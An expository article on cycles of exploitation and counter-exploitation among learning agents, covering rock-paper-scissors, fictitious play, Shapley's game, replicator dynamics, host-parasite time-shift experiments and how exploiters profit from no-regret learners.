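# Cycles of exploitation and counter-exploitation among learning agents

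## What an exploitation cycle is and how to recognise one

In a cycle of exploitation and counter-exploitation, one agent adapts its behaviour to take advantage of an opponent's habits, and in doing so develops habits that the next agent can take advantage of. The agents may be people, computer programs that learn from experience, or evolving populations of microbes. The terms used to describe these cycles come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Most of the observed cases come from machine learning and evolutionary biology. Researchers in these fields want to know whether the agents settle into stable behaviour, keep returning to earlier behaviour, or keep improving but need more and more resources to do so.

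### The biased player and the exploiter

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the main ideas. Two players move at the same time. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, paper beats rock, and equal moves draw. Suppose the winner of a round gets a payoff of 1 point, the loser gets −1, and both players get 0 for a draw. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. All other games are general-sum. For instance, two shops that keep undercutting each other can both lose money, because the customers who gain are not players in the game.

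A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each move a player can make. If a player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and draws the rest, and so earns 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. Always playing rock would earn nothing, and always playing scissors would lose 0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, meaning the strategy that earns the most against a given strategy.

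An opponent can detect a player's bias by counting past moves. In an example from *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023), someone who has played rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in 100 rounds is probably choosing moves with about those probabilities, so the opponent should favour scissors. Choosing the best reply to the whole record of past moves in every round is a learning rule called fictitious play. Counting is useful against human players, whose weaknesses, according to *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), include an inability to play completely at random.

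But always playing paper is also a habit that is easy to spot. An opponent who notices can play scissors and win 1 point every round. The paper player is an exploiter and the scissors player a counter-exploiter. The exploiter risked four times what it stood to gain, so it ends up behind if its opponent plays scissors instead of the biased mixture in more than one round in five. Exploiting more cautiously doesn't improve this ratio. An exploiter that always plays paper in a randomly chosen fifth of the rounds, and mixes all three moves equally in the rest, earns 0.05 a round from the biased player but risks losing 0.20 a round to a scissors player. The scissors player is now predictable too, and can be beaten with rock, the move the biased player favoured at the start.

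A player can stay out of this cycle by choosing each move with probability one third. It then wins, draws and loses equally often on average against any opponent, so it breaks even over many rounds. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A set of strategies with that property, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium, and rock-paper-scissors has only one. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) points out that the equilibrium player still only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, although playing paper would win every round. The protection against losses also depends on the game being zero-sum with two players. In a general-sum game, an opponent may be able to lower an equilibrium player's payoff, sometimes by accepting a lower payoff itself.

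Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this safety. It is the most that a perfectly informed opponent could win against the strategy, beyond what equilibrium play would concede:

$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) = \max_{\tau}\, u(\tau, \sigma) - v$$

Here $u(\tau,\sigma)$ is what an opponent using strategy $\tau$ earns against strategy $\sigma$, and $v$ is what that opponent would earn if both sides played the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, $v$ is zero.

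| Strategy | Earns per round against the biased player | Exploitability per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | 1 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |
| Always scissors | −0.25 | 1 |
| The biased mixture (50/25/25) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Equilibrium (one third each) | 0 | 0 |

The row with the best entry in the first column has one of the worst in the second. *StratFormer* (2026), which deals with poker-like games, warns more generally that a best response to a mistaken model of the opponent can be highly exploitable. For this reason, *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) argues that neither average winnings nor exploitability is generally enough on its own to evaluate a learning agent.

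### Cycles in the game and cycles in play

The word "cycle" can mean two things. A strategy cycle is a property of a game's rules, where strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Cycling play is a pattern of behaviour over time, where learning agents keep returning to strategies they had abandoned. A strategy cycle does not force agents to cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, two players at equilibrium have no reason to change their strategies. Agents can also return to an old strategy without a strategy cycle causing it, for example by drifting at random among strategies that do equally well.

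Average results are a poor guide to whether agents are in an exploitation cycle. If three programs enter a tournament, one always playing rock, one always paper and one always scissors, each beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three finish on zero. Three copies of a single program that drew every match would get the same scores. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) defines a purely cyclic game as one in which every agent's wins against some opponents exactly offset its losses against others. Only the results of individual pairings reveal the cycle, and even these can mislead when a participant is missing. Someone who had seen only the rock and paper programs would conclude that paper was simply better. Balduzzi and colleagues observe that it is always possible that an agent that seems outclassed belongs to a cycle whose other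 members have not yet appeared.

Average move frequencies can also conceal cycling play. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* describes a player who goes through rock, paper and scissors in strict order. The player uses each move a third of the time, as in equilibrium, so an opponent who only tallies the moves will find nothing to exploit, even though one who noticed the order could win every round.

### Three courses a contest can take

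The first possible course is convergence, which can mean that a learner's average play settles down or that its current strategy does. A learner might play mostly rock for a thousand rounds, mostly paper for the next thousand and mostly scissors for the thousand after that, then start over. After many repetitions, it has played each move very close to a third of the time, so its average play has converged to the equilibrium. But its strategy still changes every thousand rounds, and an opponent that knows the current phase can beat it in any given round.

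Real learning algorithms do cycle in this way. A no-regret learner is one whose average payoff approaches at least that of the best single action in hindsight. When two such learners play a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) start from this long-established result in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, and add that the strategies the learners actually use can cycle or behave chaotically. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin; one wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that under a broad family of learning rules, play in games of this kind almost always keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it started. A study that reported only average strategies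 would record convergence, but the opportunity for exploitation disappears only if actual play converges to equilibrium.

The second possibility is cycling, as in the earlier example of the biased player. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) describe it for two evolving populations in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*. If one population leans towards paper, selection favours scissors in the other. The spread of scissors then favours rock in the first population, which in turn favours paper in the second. Each step is an improvement against current opponents, but no individual is guaranteed to beat its own ancestors.

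In the third course, escalation, each new version beats all earlier opponents, but staying ahead takes increasing effort. Two rival programs that search ever further back through each other's records would be an example if each new release beat all the older ones and took more computing to produce.

In 1979 the zoologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs classified evolutionary contests a little differently. They proposed four long-term outcomes, which *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) lists: one side dies out, one side reaches its optimum at the other's expense, both sides settle at a local optimum, or the contest cycles forever. The contest stops in the first three. Endless escalation is not on the list, perhaps because an arms race must eventually reach some limit. In that case, escalation is a phase that precedes one of the four outcomes.

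Another pattern fits none of the three courses neatly. In *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013), simulated predators and prey produced both escalating arms races and what the study calls chases, in which the two sides moved through different behaviours without escalating. A chase is not quite cycling either, because old behaviours need not return.

The phrase "Red Queen" also has more than one meaning in this literature. It comes from the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in the same place. *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution*, a study of hosts and parasites, uses it to mean cycling as opposed to an arms race. *A host-pathogen coevolution model. Part I* (2024) distinguishes fluctuating, escalatory and chase versions, so a reader cannot tell from the phrase alone which pattern a study found.

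### Matching new versions against old opponents

A record of who is winning does not show whether two adapting agents are escalating or cycling through the same strategies. Each improvement on one side tends to cancel an improvement on the other, so the score between contemporaries can stay flat in either case. Cartlidge and Bullock call plots of such scores over time "effectively meaningless", because the opponents used as the measure keep changing.

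Keeping a learner's old versions and matching new ones against them helps distinguish a cycle from an escalation. In a cycle, some abandoned strategy beats the newest one, while in an escalation none does. Suppose a learner plays rock, then paper, then scissors, each time to beat its predecessor. Scissors beats paper but loses to rock, which the learner played two versions ago. A match against only the immediate predecessor would not reveal the cycle, because the newest version wins that match in both cases. Self-play, the practice of training an agent against its own current or past versions, has a similar problem. Its simplest form uses only the latest version as the opponent and assumes that an agent able to beat that version can beat all the others. Balduzzi and colleagues show that this assumption fails where strategies form cycles.

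Microbiologists can run this test on living things, because many microbes survive freezing. In a time-shift experiment, they thaw bacteria from one date and expose them to viruses from earlier, the same and later dates. *Phage-driven coevolution reveals trade-off between antibiotic and phage resistance in Salmonella anatum* gives the usual reading of the results: a steady rise in resistance or infectivity from past to future indicates escalation, and a peak or dip in between indicates fluctuation. Telling the two patterns apart requires samples from several past dates. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* reports that viruses on horse chestnut leaves were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and worse at infecting those from four months earlier. A comparison with last month's bacteria alone would have suggested that the viruses were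 making progress. In laboratory cultures of bacteria and viruses, experimenters more often find escalation.

In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced a chart for computer simulations that shows the best individual of each generation playing the best opponents of every earlier generation. Steady progress should appear as a smooth change of shade across the chart, and regular cycling as diagonal bands. Cartlidge and Bullock looked at 22 published charts of this kind and found that 8 showed progress, 4 showed no progress and 10 had an irregular tartan pattern. None had regular bands. Using simulated rock-paper-scissors players, they demonstrated that irregular cycling and random drift can both produce the tartan pattern, which some researchers had taken as evidence of cycling. So a loss to an old opponent rules out escalation but doesn't establish a cycle. To establish one, an observer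 has to look at the strategies themselves and check that old ones return in the order in which they beat one another.

An agent that beats all its old opponents may have learned to beat only them. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* therefore separates progress against current opponents, against earlier opponents and against all possible opponents, and estimates the last using opponents from independent runs, which the agent has never faced. The training method also affects what the test finds. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model evolve small programs that fight for control of a simulated computer, and counted every trio in which a beat b, b beat c and c beat a. Training each new program against the full history of champions, rather than only the latest, produced 77% fewer such trios. The rules of the game were the same in both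 conditions, so the drop is evidence about which strategies the training reached, not about how many cycles the game contains.

The test also cannot distinguish an escalation from a convergence still under way. A learner converging on a strong final strategy may beat all its earlier opponents for a long time. One clue is the rate of progress, which *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) defines as the gain in performance against older opponents divided by the number of generations it took. A rate that falls towards zero suggests that the contest is settling, though it could equally mean that further gains have become harder.

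To decide between those readings, an observer has to measure the total resources both sides use, which match results do not record. In a zero-sum game the two scores add up to zero however long the players prepared, and a contest in which both sides double their computing every month can produce the same scores as one in which both have stopped trying. The resources to count include computing time, training matches, hours of engineering or, in bacteria, the growth that a resistant strain gives up. Heavy use of resources is not by itself a sign of escalation, since cycling also consumes them, though it achieves less. The observer can instead compare the resources needed for each new winning version with those needed for the one before. The agents are cycling if that amount stays level while old strategies keep returning, and escalating if it rises while old opponents keep losing.

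## Theorems on whether learning settles down

Since the 1950s, mathematicians have been proving theorems about players who keep adapting to each other. Each theorem assumes a fixed game and learning rule and describes play over unlimited time, so it can distinguish convergence from cycling more clearly than an experiment of limited length. These theorems have little bearing on escalation, because the players choose from the same short list of moves throughout and finding a reply is about as hard in the millionth round as in the first. Whether learning settles down depends mostly on whether the game is zero-sum, and on whether "settling down" refers to average play or to the players' current moves.

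### Fictitious play by hand

George Brown introduced fictitious play in 1951 as a way of computing equilibria. Let the table $A$ hold the row player's payoffs in a zero-sum game, and let $x_t$ and $y_t$ count how often the row and column players have used each of their moves in the first $t$ rounds. In the next round both players choose at the same time:

$$i_{t+1} \in \arg\max_i\,(A y_t)_i, \qquad j_{t+1} \in \arg\min_j\,(A^{\top} x_t)_j$$

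Each entry of $A y_t$ is what one of the row player's moves would have earned against the column player's record so far. The column player minimises because it loses whatever the row player gains.

In rock-paper-scissors, rock's score is the number of times the opponent has played scissors minus the number of times it has played paper. Paper and scissors are scored the same way. If both players open with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors, they have identical records and follow the same rule, so they make the same move in every round.

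| Round | Both players choose | Rock's score afterwards | Paper's score | Scissors' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | Paper | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Paper | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Paper | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | Scissors | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | Scissors | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 7 | Scissors | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 8 | Scissors | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 9 | Scissors | 2 | −4 | 2 |
| 10 | Rock | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| 11 | Rock | 2 | −2 | 0 |
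| 12 | Rock | 2 | −1 | −1 |

The run of rock that starts in round 10 lasts seven rounds, and the run of paper that follows lasts nine. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the general pattern, in which each run is two rounds longer than the one before. After 900 rounds, each player has chosen rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times. A rival who knew only these totals could win about 0.02 points a round. But both players have just chosen scissors 59 times in a row and will choose rock for the next 61 rounds, so a rival who noticed the runs could win nearly every round.

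Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. The example shows how this can happen while play keeps rotating. The first $n$ runs take $n^2$ rounds, and the last of them takes $2n-1$, so its share of all rounds so far is about $2/n$, which shrinks towards zero.

Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, gives the exact statement of Robinson's theorem, which is that from any start and under any rule for breaking ties, the distance between the players' frequencies and the set of equilibria eventually falls below any threshold and stays there. The distance is to the whole set rather than to one equilibrium, which matters when a game has many. In one of Moon's examples, the row player has two moves and the column player has three. Against the first two columns, the row player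 earns 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, and against the third it earns 1/4 with either move. Any strategy that plays the first row with probability between 25% and 75% is then an equilibrium strategy for the row player.

While the row player's average is inside this range, the column player answers with the third column, which gives the row player no reason to change, so it repeats its current move until its average leaves the range. The column player then exploits the overused move, the row player switches, and the average moves back across the range. Moon proved that in games of this type, if the average starts outside the equilibrium set, it never settles on a point, however the players break ties. This does the row player little harm, because every average inside the range is safe.

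### The speed of convergence

Robinson's theorem guarantees convergence, but players could remain exploitable for many rounds if convergence is slow. Researchers measure progress by the duality gap, which is the sum of the two players' exploitabilities when each plays its average strategy. Robinson's argument implies that in a game with $m$ moves for one player and $n$ for the other, the gap after $t$ rounds shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$. For a game with three moves a side, that is $t^{-1/4}$, so halving the gap could take sixteen times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured a rate of $t^{-1/2}$ for all zero-sum games, under which halving the gap takes four times as many rounds. The gap shrinks at this rate in the rock-paper-scissors example above.

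Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan found a much slower case in 2014, but it required that ties always be broken in the most damaging way. Wang removed that requirement with a ten-move game in which no ties occur after the first round and the gap shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$. The game joins three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play circulates inside one copy for a long time before moving to the next, and the payoffs linking the copies cancel much of the progress made in the previous copy.

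Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) showed in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that no single power of $t$ bounds the gap in all zero-sum games. For every whole number $k \geq 2$, they built a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ moves per player in which the gap shrinks as $t^{-1/k}$, again without ties after the opening round. For $k=8$, each player has 76 moves, and halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds. They had the construction checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs line by line.

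These games were specially built, and nobody has shown the same result for ordinary games. Karlin's rate holds for a generalised family of rock-paper-scissors games when both players start alike. It also holds, under a fixed order for breaking ties, for games whose only non-zero payoffs are positive rewards for matching. Abernethy and colleagues leave open which other games have this rate.

Changing the algorithm can also help. In ordinary fictitious play, the newest best response gets a weight of $1/t$ after $t$ rounds. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026) instead chooses the weight that shrinks the gap most, subject to a small minimum, and proves that the gap then falls in proportion to $1/t$, with a constant that depends on the game. But choosing the weight requires both players' strategies in a single calculation, so the method is good for computing an equilibrium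 but unlikely to describe how two rivals learn.

### Shapley's game

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley showed that Robinson's theorem does not extend to general-sum games. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play Algorithm in Repeated Games* (Wu, Mu and Yang, 2024) gives his example in its simplest form. Each player has three moves. The row player earns 1 if the moves match. The column player earns 1 if its move is one step ahead of the row player's, which happens at (1,2), (2,3) and (3,1), with the row player's move listed first. All other payoffs are zero. In the only equilibrium, both players use each move a third of the time, and each earns an average of a third of a point per round.

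Under fictitious play, the row player copies the column player's most frequent move, and the column player chooses the move one ahead of the row player's most frequent move. If both start with move 1 and repeat their previous move when scores are tied, play goes as follows.

| Run | Row's move | Column's move | Who earns 1 | Rounds in the run | Rounds so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Row | 1 | 1 |
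| 2 | 1 | 2 | Column | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | Row | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | Column | 7 | 14 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | Row | 12 | 26 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | Column | 19 | 45 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | Row | 29 | 74 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | Column | 44 | 118 |

The seventh run returns to the starting moves, so the cycle has six steps. To see why the runs lengthen, consider a run in which the column player has just switched from move 2 to move 3. The row player will go on playing 2 until 3 overtakes it in the column player's record. The lead that 3 has to make up consists of what 2 gained on 1 in the previous run plus what 1 had gained on 3 two runs before that. The same reasoning applies at every step, so from the fifth run on the lengths $T_n$ satisfy

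$$T_n = T_{n-1} + T_{n-3} + 3,$$

where the 3 counts the extra rounds needed to get past ties. Each run therefore ends up about 1.466 times as long as the one before (the solution of $\lambda^3 = \lambda^2 + 1$), and a full lap takes about ten times as long as the previous lap.

In rock-paper-scissors each run is two rounds longer than the last, but here the latest run makes up about 32% of all rounds played so far, however long the players continue. The share of each of the row player's moves eventually swings between about 13% and 59% and never settles at a third.

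Both players do better in this cycle than at equilibrium, even though each run ends because one player has found a way to profit from the other's habit. In every round, exactly one player scores a point, because the cycle avoids the three combinations in which neither player scores. Each player's long-run average score stays between about 0.41 and 0.59, compared with 0.33 at equilibrium.

### Random starts and small changes to the game

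In *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, Ganzfried (2022) argued that the problem largely disappears if the players begin from random mixed strategies. His version of the game pays both players nothing if they match, and otherwise pays one of them 2 and the other 1. He ran fictitious play from 100,000 random starting points for 100,000 rounds each. In 33,403 cases, neither player could then gain more than 0.0001 by switching from their average strategy, so trying three starting points should yield an equilibrium about once.

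Convergence to the equilibrium frequencies is good enough for computing an equilibrium. It is much weaker as an account of how learners behave, and not only because two-thirds of the starts failed to converge. Each player's first reply is equally likely to be any of the three moves, so the two first replies coincide a third of the time, and these are the starts that succeeded. The players then make the same move as each other in every round, running through the three moves in strict order. This produces the equilibrium frequencies, but the players earn nothing because their moves always match. Equilibrium play would bring them an average of 2 points a round between them, and the six-step cycle would bring them 3.

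Sparrow, van Strien and Harris (2018), in *Fictitious Play in 3 × 3 Games*, studied a continuous-time version of fictitious play, in which the players' averages drift towards their current best responses. In Shapley's original game, every starting position leads to the six-step cycle. They then varied the payoffs using a parameter $\beta$, which is zero in the original game. It sets how much the row player earns for being one step ahead and how much the column player loses when the moves match.

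Up to $\beta \approx 0.618$, the players typically end up on Shapley's cycle. At that exact value, rescaling the column player's payoffs makes the game zero-sum, and the averages converge, though the order of moves follows no regular cycle. Between about 0.618 and 0.915, play becomes chaotic, and the players switch strategies in no repeating order. Above 0.915, a regular six-step cycle reappears, but now both players try to stay one step ahead. Play that fails to converge therefore need not cycle, and an observer who expected old strategies to return in a fixed order would miss the chaotic cases.

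### The replicator dynamic and recurrence

Fictitious players jump to a new move as soon as it takes the lead. Many real learners shift gradually, and the standard model of gradual change comes from biology. Suppose a population contains individuals that use different strategies, and let $x_s$ be the share that uses strategy $s$. The replicator dynamic is the rule

$$\dot{x}_s = x_s\,(u_s - \bar{u}),$$

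where $\dot{x}_s$ is the rate at which the share changes, $u_s$ is what the strategy currently earns and $\bar{u}$ is the population's average earnings. Strategies that do better than average spread, and the rest decline.

The same equation describes a single learner. Suppose it keeps a running total $y_s$ of what each move would have earned, and chooses each move with a probability proportional to $e^{y_s}$. Differentiating these probabilities gives the replicator dynamic. The rule belongs to a large family in which the learner picks the mixed strategy

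$$x = \arg\max_{x}\,\{\langle y, x\rangle - h(x)\}.$$

Here $\langle y, x\rangle$ is what the mixture $x$ would have earned in the past, and $h$ is a penalty, called a regulariser, that stops the learner from putting all its probability on the action that has earned the most so far. Without the penalty, the rule becomes fictitious play.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that, for this whole family, play almost always keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it started. The theorem requires play in continuous time, a penalty that is strictly convex and smooth enough, and a game with an equilibrium in which every player uses every move with positive probability. The game must be zero-sum, a network of players joined by pairwise zero-sum games, or a rescaled version of one of these. The players may use different penalties.

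Matching pennies shows why. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which the two players show heads. Under the replicator dynamic, the product $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$ stays constant. Suppose the player who wants to match shows heads 80% of the time and the other player 50%, which makes the product 0.04. The other player moves away from heads until it shows them only 20% of the time, by which point the first has dropped back to 50%. The first player's probability then falls to 20%, the second's climbs to 80%, and both return to their starting values. The product is 0.0625 at the equilibrium, so the players never reach it.

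In larger games, a similar conserved quantity keeps the players at a distance from equilibrium but doesn't determine their path. The dynamics also preserve volume in the space of accumulated payoff differences, so a set of starting points can't shrink to a single point. Because the points also stay within a bounded region, almost all of them must keep returning close to where they started.

If no equilibrium uses every move, the players gradually drop the moves that equilibria leave out and wander among the rest. Actual play can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium, in which each player uses a pure strategy. These learners still do very well by the usual standard, average regret, which is the shortfall against the best fixed strategy in hindsight. It falls in proportion to $1/t$ whatever the opponents do, so low regret is not evidence that play has settled.

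The continuous-time condition limits the theorem because a program that updates in separate rounds moves in straight steps and can drift off the curve the theorem describes.

### Which cycles are stable

Outside zero-sum games, a cycle matters in practice only if learners reach it and return to it after a disturbance. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, work out which cycles have this property. They draw a point for every combination of moves, and an arrow from one combination to another wherever a single player does at least as well by changing its own move. They show that a closed route along the arrows is stable under the replicator dynamic exactly when it is stable under best-response dynamics, the smooth form of fictitious play.

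This happens because the two rules become nearly the same as a cycle continues and the differences between accumulated payoffs grow. A rule that weights moves by $e^{y_s}$ then puts almost all its probability on the move with the highest accumulated payoff. Under the replicator dynamic, learners in Shapley's game therefore linger near one combination of moves before passing quickly to the next, where they linger again.

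To test whether a given cycle is stable, Biggar and Papadimitriou compute a matrix that turns the players' accumulated payoffs at the start of a lap into those at the end. The cycle is stable if one real eigenvalue of this matrix is larger in absolute value than all the others, and if play starting from its eigenvector passes through the moves of the cycle in the right order and spends a positive time at each. In Shapley's game this eigenvalue is about ten, so each lap lasts about ten times as long as the one before. The test takes time polynomial in the size of the problem. Finding a stable cycle may be much harder, and it is unknown whether a polynomial-time method exists.

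One class of cycles passes the test without any calculation. A cycle with no arrow leading out of it is an attractor of the replicator dynamic, and if it also has more than four steps, it is stable under both rules. The six-step cycle in Ganzfried's version of Shapley's game is of this kind, because at each step only one player can gain, and only by making the move that continues the cycle. Some starting points avoid the cycle, but a whole region of others leads to it.

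J. S. Jordan's 1993 game shows the same thing with three players who each choose heads or tails. The first wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. If play starts at three heads, exactly one player is dissatisfied at each step. The third player switches to tails, then the second, then the first. They then switch back to heads in the same order, which completes the cycle in six steps.

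If a satisfied player scores 1 point, the three players together score 2 points a round on the cycle, compared with an average of 1.5 at equilibrium, where they toss fair coins. Robert Kleinberg and colleagues had already shown in 2011 that in a family of games built on this pattern, payoffs on the cycle can exceed those at equilibrium by an arbitrarily large factor. Findings like these have led some theorists to treat the cycle as the natural outcome of such games, and experimenters have tested whether its time average predicts how people play.

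Four-step cycles behave differently. Each player on a cycle has to change its move at least twice to get back to where it started, so a four-step cycle involves only two players with two moves each, as in matching pennies. Biggar and Papadimitriou show that a full lap of such a cycle returns the accumulated payoffs to exactly their earlier values. Every lap therefore takes the same time, so each lap's share of the total playing time shrinks towards zero and the averages converge to equilibrium. These cycles last only if no unused move would give a higher payoff than the equilibrium does. Even then they are not stable in the strict sense, because a disturbance shifts play onto a neighbouring loop, where it stays.

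Fictitious play converges in almost all games where one player has two moves, but often only the averages settle, while the players cycle through four combinations of moves forever. In two-player games whose equilibrium uses every move, longer cycles never bring the averages to equilibrium. The rotation in the rock-paper-scissors table does not contradict this, because it relies on both players switching in the same round, which a slight difference in their starting scores can prevent.

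### Impossibility theorems and ways around them

Fictitious play fails to reach equilibrium in Shapley's game, and Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no rule in a large class leads to equilibrium in every game. The class consists of smooth rules in continuous time under which each player adjusts its strategy using everyone's current strategies and its own payoffs, without knowing the other players' payoffs. The result holds even if one considers only games with a single equilibrium.

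Jason Milionis and co-authors proved in 2023 that knowing everyone's payoffs would not be enough either. In some games, no continuous learning rule can both stay put at every equilibrium and bring play to equilibrium from every other starting point, if that convergence must survive arbitrarily small disturbances. The proof uses exceptional games, which would lose the property it relies on if their payoffs changed slightly. But a second part of the theorem, about approximate equilibria, applies to a range of games too large to dismiss as exceptional.

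Both theorems are about rules that must work in all games, so one can avoid their conclusions by restricting the games. In a zero-sum game, a player who knows its own payoffs also knows the opponent's, so the restriction that Hart and Mas-Colell imposed has no effect. Fictitious play also converges in potential games, where a single function gives what any player gains by changing its move, for example when all players share the same goal. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) extended the guarantee to some mixtures of the two. If a game is equivalent to a zero-sum game or a common-interest game, fictitious play still converges when the game's competitive and cooperative parts are combined in any proportion. Wu and colleagues extended the guarantee to three-move games in which neither player has a mixed strategy that would leave the other indifferent among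 all three moves. The guarantee cannot cover every game, because fictitious play fails to converge in Shapley's game, which is also a mixture of competition and cooperation.

A weaker form of convergence holds in any game. When all players are no-regret learners, the record of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. At such an equilibrium, no player would have gained by committing to one fixed move before play began. This requirement is so weak that players can meet it using only strictly dominated moves, which do worse than some alternative whatever the others do, as in an example Mertikopoulos and colleagues point to.

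In zero-sum games there is also a way to make actual play converge, and it takes only a small change to the learning rule. An optimistic learner counts the latest payoffs twice and subtracts the ones before, which amounts to guessing that the opponent will continue in the direction it has just moved. Consider matching pennies near its equilibrium, and let $a$ and $b$ be the amounts by which the two players' probabilities of heads differ from one half. An ordinary learner that takes steps of size 0.1 follows

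$$a_{t+1} = a_t + 0.1\,b_t, \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t - 0.1\,a_t.$$

The distance from equilibrium, $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, grows by about 0.5% in each round. This is the drift that the continuous-time theorem leaves out, and it doubles the distance roughly every 140 rounds until one of the probabilities reaches its limit. The optimistic version is

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + 0.1\,(2b_t - b_{t-1}), \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t - 0.1\,(2a_t - a_{t-1}).$$

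Now the players spiral in towards the equilibrium, and their distance from it shrinks by about 0.5% a round, halving roughly every 140 rounds. In 2021 Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues proved that optimistic gradient updates with small enough steps converge in this way in every finite two-player zero-sum game, at a rate that depends on the game. Other researchers have since applied the idea to fictitious play. Extra regularisation can also damp the rotation, and the developers of a program for the board game Stratego relied on it in training.

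The guarantee holds only if both players follow the rule and learn after each round what each of their possible moves would have earned. It does not cover an opponent that uses its knowledge of how the learner updates to choose its own moves.

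## Theorems on exploiting an opponent that learns, and what it costs

The theorems on convergence assume that players follow their learning rules without trying to influence what the others learn. But a player who knows an opponent's rule can choose each move partly for its effect on the opponent's later behaviour. How much the player gains from this depends on whether the opponent randomises, whether the game is zero-sum and how much memory each side has.

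### Simulating a fictitious player

Fictitious play is deterministic except when it breaks ties, so an opponent who has kept the same record of past moves can compute the next move in advance. Suppose a fictitious player opens with rock and breaks ties in the order rock, paper, scissors.

| Round | Fictitious player | Exploiter | Exploiter's record afterwards (rock, paper, scissors) |
|---|---|---|---|
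| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | 1, 1, 1 |
| 4 | Rock | Paper | 1, 2, 1 |

After round 3 all three replies are tied again, so the sequence repeats and the fictitious player loses every round. After 3,000 rounds both players have used each move exactly 1,000 times, as in equilibrium, but the fictitious player has lost 3,000 points, while repeating any single move throughout would have broken even. Its regret is therefore 3,000, or one point per round, so fictitious play is not a no-regret rule. Robinson's convergence theorem does not cover this case because it applies only when both players use fictitious play.

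### Randomised learners in zero-sum games

A no-regret learner avoids this fate by choosing at random and shifting its probabilities gradually. Let $U_T$ be the exploiter's total winnings after $T$ rounds of a zero-sum game, $v$ its equilibrium payoff per round and $R_T$ the learner's regret. Whatever mixture of moves the exploiter has used, some fixed reply would have held it to an average of $v$ or less. The learner did worse than the best fixed reply by $R_T$, and every point it lost went to the exploiter, so

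$$U_T \le vT + R_T.$$

Suppose the learner behind the replicator dynamic has a learning rate $\eta$, so that it chooses each move $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\eta y_s}$. If the game has $n$ moves and payoffs between −1 and 1, the learner's regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\ln n/\eta + \eta T/2$. In 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the best choice of $\eta$ limits an exploiter to about 148 points, compared with the 10,000 it would have won against the fictitious player.

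Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, turn the inequality into an equation. The exploiter's winnings above $vT$ equal the learner's regret minus a penalty. The penalty is $T$ times the amount by which the exploiter's average strategy would fall short of $v$ against a best reply. An exploiter can therefore win more than $vT$ in the long run only if its average strategy stays close to an equilibrium strategy.

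The exploiter can still profit from the learner's movements. In matching pennies, suppose the exploiter wins when the coins differ and alternates heads and tails. After each heads, the learner leans towards heads, so the exploiter's tails wins slightly more than half the time. The tails then cancels the heads in the learner's totals, and the learner returns to 50%. The exploiter earns nothing on average in odd rounds and about $\eta$ in each even round, for a total of about $\eta T/2$. With $\eta = 0.01$, this is about 50 points in 10,000 rounds. A lower learning rate would reduce the loss, but the learner would take longer to correct its initial mistakes, which produces the other term in the regret bound.

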